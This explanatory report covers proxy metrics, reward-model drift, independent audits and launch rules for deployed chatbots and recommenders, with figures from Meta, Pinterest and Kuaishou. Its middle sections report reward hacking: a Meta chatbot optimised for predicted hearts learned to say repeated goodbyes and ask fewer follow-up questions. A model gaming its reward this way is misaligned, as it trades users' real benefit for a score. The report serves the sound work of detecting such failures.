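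Meta adopted a cap after a disappointing release of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained successive versions against a reward model and tested each on live traffic. The company tracked a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on users' conversations but 43.7% on internal ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a seven-day A/B test.

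Meta now keeps win rates below 65% and aims for 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. These results come from deployment, but the limit is based mainly on one failure, and the team also changed its data and annotation guidelines to curb version 12's heavy use of emojis. The limit also protects only engagement, which is a proxy for what people get out of talking to an AI character.

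A *guardrail* is a metric that must not worsen by more than a set amount if a change is to launch. Pinterest's bucket method makes guardrails affordable. According to Xu and colleagues, the company uses it to estimate the prevalence of six kinds of content in about 100 experiments a day, and it covers over 20 times as many test groups as direct labelling would for the same budget. A guardrail on each launch can still miss a gradual decline. If each of 20 launches lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points, few tests will detect the drop, but satisfaction will fall by 6 points in total. A company-wide holdout can reveal this cumulative decline.

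Adding a model of human judgements to the objective can work and still do damage. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared two weights for it in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per group.

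| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading conversations. Lowering the weight on predicted hearts to 0.1 prevented the obvious repetition, but "bye" was still nearly three times as common as before, and the safety score fell by about as much as it had at the higher weight. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

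Replacing a proxy often exchanges one set of errors for another. The Chinese video app Kuaishou had trained its recommender with a reward model, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) presents direct signals from users as a way to reduce reward hacking. The new signal compares how long someone plays a video with how long that person played earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter count as successes and explicit dislikes as failures. In live tests on the main app, the new signal raised time in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for the reward model. However, it raised likes by only 2.4% and comments by 0.9%, while the reward model raised them by 6.6% and 15.5%. Neither version is clearly better for users, since playing time is still a proxy with many of the faults of YouTube's watch time.

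Sometimes the best choice is to accept a loss. Han and colleagues considered the lighter weight a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness, even though the helpfulness score fell 4%. An operator who accepts a loss should record its size, who accepted it and when to review it. Without that record, the next team may treat the lower score as normal and accept a further loss.

### When the check becomes training data

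Each of these responses needs continuing human judgements to show whether it worked. If the operator trains a better proxy on the audit sample, that training pushes the system to score well on those judgements, and a good score no longer shows that the system serves the target. The audit sample is nonetheless the obvious source of training data, because the operator has already paid for it and it represents what users see.

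An operator can spoil an audit by using it to choose between versions of a system, even without training on it. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions of a ranker, collects 1,000 audit answers for each, and picks the version with the highest satisfaction. Through luck alone, the winner will look about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. The team should therefore measure the winner again on fresh answers.

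Four kinds of separation help to keep a check independent.

| Keep separate | Fault this can expose | Fault it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Samples: never train on audited items | The system has fitted particular answers | The question misses what matters |
| Questions: ask about something the system isn't trained to predict | Ratings are high for the wrong reason | One bias affects both answers |
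| Judges: use people or models with no role in training | The training judges have peculiar habits | All the judges make the same mistake |
| Timing: check outcomes weeks or months later | Early appeal fades | Users are left with a lasting false belief |

Separate samples are the easiest to arrange. A platform that collects 5,000 survey answers a month might train on 4,000 and reserve 1,000. It should split the answers by user, because a model can learn a person's habits from their other answers. Measuring satisfaction on 1,000 answers instead of 5,000 raises the margin of error on a 62% rate from 1.3 points to 3.0.

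The heart experiment shows why separate samples aren't enough. Before using the prediction model in training, Han and colleagues compared its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the hearts those versions had received, and found a correlation of 0.95. None of those versions had been directly optimised for hearts. When the researchers did optimise for them, real users gave more hearts, as the model predicted, so a fresh sample of hearts would have confirmed the improvement. The damage appeared in the helpfulness and safety scores, which measure different things, and in conversations that staff read.

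Judges need to be independent of each other as well as of the system. A common safeguard is an *ensemble*, which averages the scores of several reward models or judging models so that their individual errors partly cancel. If J judges have errors of the same size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four judging models were worth only about 1.5. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

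In one experiment, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and judges picked the best. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. It also reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average. But about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the judges failed to pick one for most of those problems. The evidence for ensembles here comes only from experiments with small models and no human evaluation.

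Agreement among judges also can't rule out a shared error. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so the operator needs evidence from outside the group. Another language model may not supply it. Two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

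Audit labels also need to be cleaner than training labels. Nie and colleagues had three people compare each pair of chatbot answers, then trained a preference model on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. The model's measured accuracy rose by about 1 point when tested on single verdicts, but by 4 points on pairs where all three people agreed. Noise in the single verdicts had hidden most of the improvement. An operator with a fixed budget can therefore train on single reviews and use the extra reviews for the audit. The operator should still report the disputed items separately, because leaving them out would test the system only on easy cases.

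### What checks Pinterest's audit, and a survey-trained feed

Dobi and colleagues explain that Pinterest uses its audit labels only for measurement and never for enforcement. Suppose 0.10% of views go to content that breaks a rule, and the labeller catches 80% of it. If Pinterest also used that labeller to remove posts, it could remove everything the labeller recognised. Measured prevalence would then fall to zero, while true prevalence would still be 0.02%.

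The separation isn't complete. The enforcement models' risk scores help choose which posts Pinterest samples, although the weighting corrects for this. When the company updates those models, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores to check that the two estimates agree. Experts also tell enforcement staff what they learn when a recurring popular post turns out to be a new kind of threat. This seems a reasonable compromise, because enforcement staff learn what kind of content to look for without training their models on the audit's verdicts, and the next random sample still includes violations that nobody has studied.

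Pinterest also sets goals for prevalence, so its teams are under some pressure to improve the audit's result. A team could meet its goal by narrowing the policy or making the labeller more lenient. Experts must approve changes to the labeller's instructions, and the company stores the versions of the model, instructions and policy behind each day's figure. Someone investigating a sudden improvement can therefore check whether the labeller changed that day. The guardrail estimates in experiments depend on the same labels, so they share the labeller's errors. Human checks of random items are better evidence of whether the labels are right.

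A feed trained on survey answers, such as the one that uses the Reels survey model, needs a similar arrangement, because better answers to the same survey aren't independent evidence that the feed has improved. Meta could ask a random group of viewers whether videos were worth their time and never train on the answers. It could also have raters assess a random sample of videos, and keep a holdout group without the survey model for at least six months to see whether people come back.

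Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues noted that long holdouts deny some users a better version and require engineers to maintain the old one. They still concluded that even a few long experiments are worth running, because a company can't validate its short-run measures without them. A short-run measure that works for one kind of change may also fail for another. For example, a measure validated on notification experiments could mislead a team testing a ranking change.

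### Weekly or quarterly reviews

How often to review depends on how quickly the system changes and how much harm can build up before anyone notices. A ranker that retrains every night goes through 91 versions in a quarter, so a quarterly review that finds a drop in quality doesn't show which version caused it.

Suppose a video platform can collect 5,200 survey answers a quarter, either 400 each week or all in the final week. So far, 62% of viewers have said that a video was worth their time, and the feed serves 100 million views a week. On the weekly plan, the platform pools all the answers since the quarter began and checks the results 13 times, so it raises an alarm only when satisfaction has fallen by at least 2.9 standard errors. On the quarterly plan, it checks once, and a fall of 1.96 standard errors is enough. The table assumes that satisfaction falls at the start of the quarter and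 treats the original 62% as exact.

| Fall in satisfaction | Weekly plan: time until an 80% chance of an alarm | Worthwhile views lost by then | Worthwhile views lost by the quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 week | 10 million | 130 million |
| 5 points | 4 weeks | 20 million | 65 million |
| 3 points | 10 weeks | 30 million | 39 million |
| 2 points | More than 13 weeks | More than 26 million | 26 million |

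The weekly plan is far better at detecting a large fall. For a fall of 2 points, it has a 53% chance of raising an alarm by the end of the quarter, compared with 84% for the quarterly plan, because repeated tests require a stricter threshold. Most platforms should probably prefer the weekly plan, since large falls do the most damage. If satisfaction falls in week 10, however, pooling dilutes the change with nine weeks of good answers. The platform can also test the latest four weeks separately, provided it counts those tests when it sets the threshold.

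Expert reviews are too slow and expensive to run weekly at this scale, so a platform might schedule them quarterly and before any launch that optimizes the proxy more heavily. Where a missed case can kill someone, as with sepsis alerts, the operator should review more often than the retraining schedule alone would require.

Reward models can become outdated quickly. Nie and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons from live chats collected four to six weeks after its latest training data. Guessing on these comparisons would be right 50% of the time.

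| Latest training data | Next batch | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining on that batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | October 2024 | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| October 2024 | November 2024 | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| November 2024 | December 2024 | 54.6% | 66.9% |

A reward model that was useful in September was barely better than chance on October's conversations. This may be partly because newer versions' answers are more alike and harder to rank. In a separate live test, training the chatbot on prompts from its latest traffic instead of older traffic raised engagement depth by 10.6%.

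This deployment evidence supports frequent refreshing, but it covers only engagement and agreement with annotators. Wolf and colleagues tested whether refreshed preferences reduce overoptimisation, but only in simulation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further and makes small updates to the reward model while the chat model is still training. Refreshing the reward model makes a separate audit more important, because each update turns more human judgements into training data.

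### Rules to agree on before the results arrive

A team that has spent months on a launch will find reasons to doubt an audit with bad results. It should therefore set its thresholds, including the largest drop it will tolerate, before it sees any results.

The usual test checks whether satisfaction fell significantly, which gives teams an incentive to use small samples. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points, and a test with 4,000 answers per group finds a fall of 1 point. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 1.1. The fall isn't significant, but the true fall could still exceed the tolerance. A stricter rule allows a launch only if the interval excludes a fall of more than 2 points. Under this rule, a harmless change needs about 9,200 answers per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

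The team also needs a written rule for when the proxy and the reviewers disagree. One version would be:

| Proxy | Human judgements | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Interval excludes a fall beyond the tolerance | Launch |
| Up | Interval includes falls on both sides of the tolerance | Collect more answers before deciding |
| Up | Whole interval is beyond the tolerance | Check the labels, and don't launch if they hold up |
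| Up | Expert reviewers are uneasy but have no figures | Have someone else read a random sample before launch |
| Down | Up | Run a longer test before rejecting the change |

The last row allows for changes such as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which reduced watch time before increasing it.

One named person should be able to stop a launch, and that person's own goals shouldn't depend on the proxy. Pinterest alerts an on-call employee, which starts an investigation but doesn't settle who decides. The rule should allow exceptions, because participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture. Whoever makes an exception should write down the reason and a date for checking the result. Participants also preferred simple measures to elaborate ones, because people lose trust in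 a metric when nobody can explain why it moved.

How readily a team should stop a launch depends on how much harm false alarms and missed drift would do. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed launches are harmful, and a test catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will catch 16 harmful launches and flag 49 harmless ones, which is about three false alarms for every real one. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms.

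Repeating the test on a fresh sample after each alarm would leave only about 2 false alarms, but it would catch 13 harmful launches instead of 16. If missing a harmful launch is more than about 15 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the platform should act on the first alarm; otherwise, it should confirm the alarm first. This comparison ignores the cost of the second sample and assumes the change is not live during the wait. If users already have the new version, the platform can roll back at once and investigate afterwards.

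Investigating a false alarm can still be useful. Dobi and colleagues report that when the labeller wrongly flags a post, experts usually find that the post comes close to breaking the rule. A false rise in prevalence can therefore still reflect a worse experience for users.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue that when a language model judges whether AI agents have completed their tasks, wrongly passing a broken agent is worse than wrongly failing a good one, because the broken agent goes into use while the good one only needs a retry. They rewrote a judging model's instructions using tasks with known outcomes, and the share of failed tasks that it wrongly passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference was only three tasks in a small experiment, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did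 not improve significantly.
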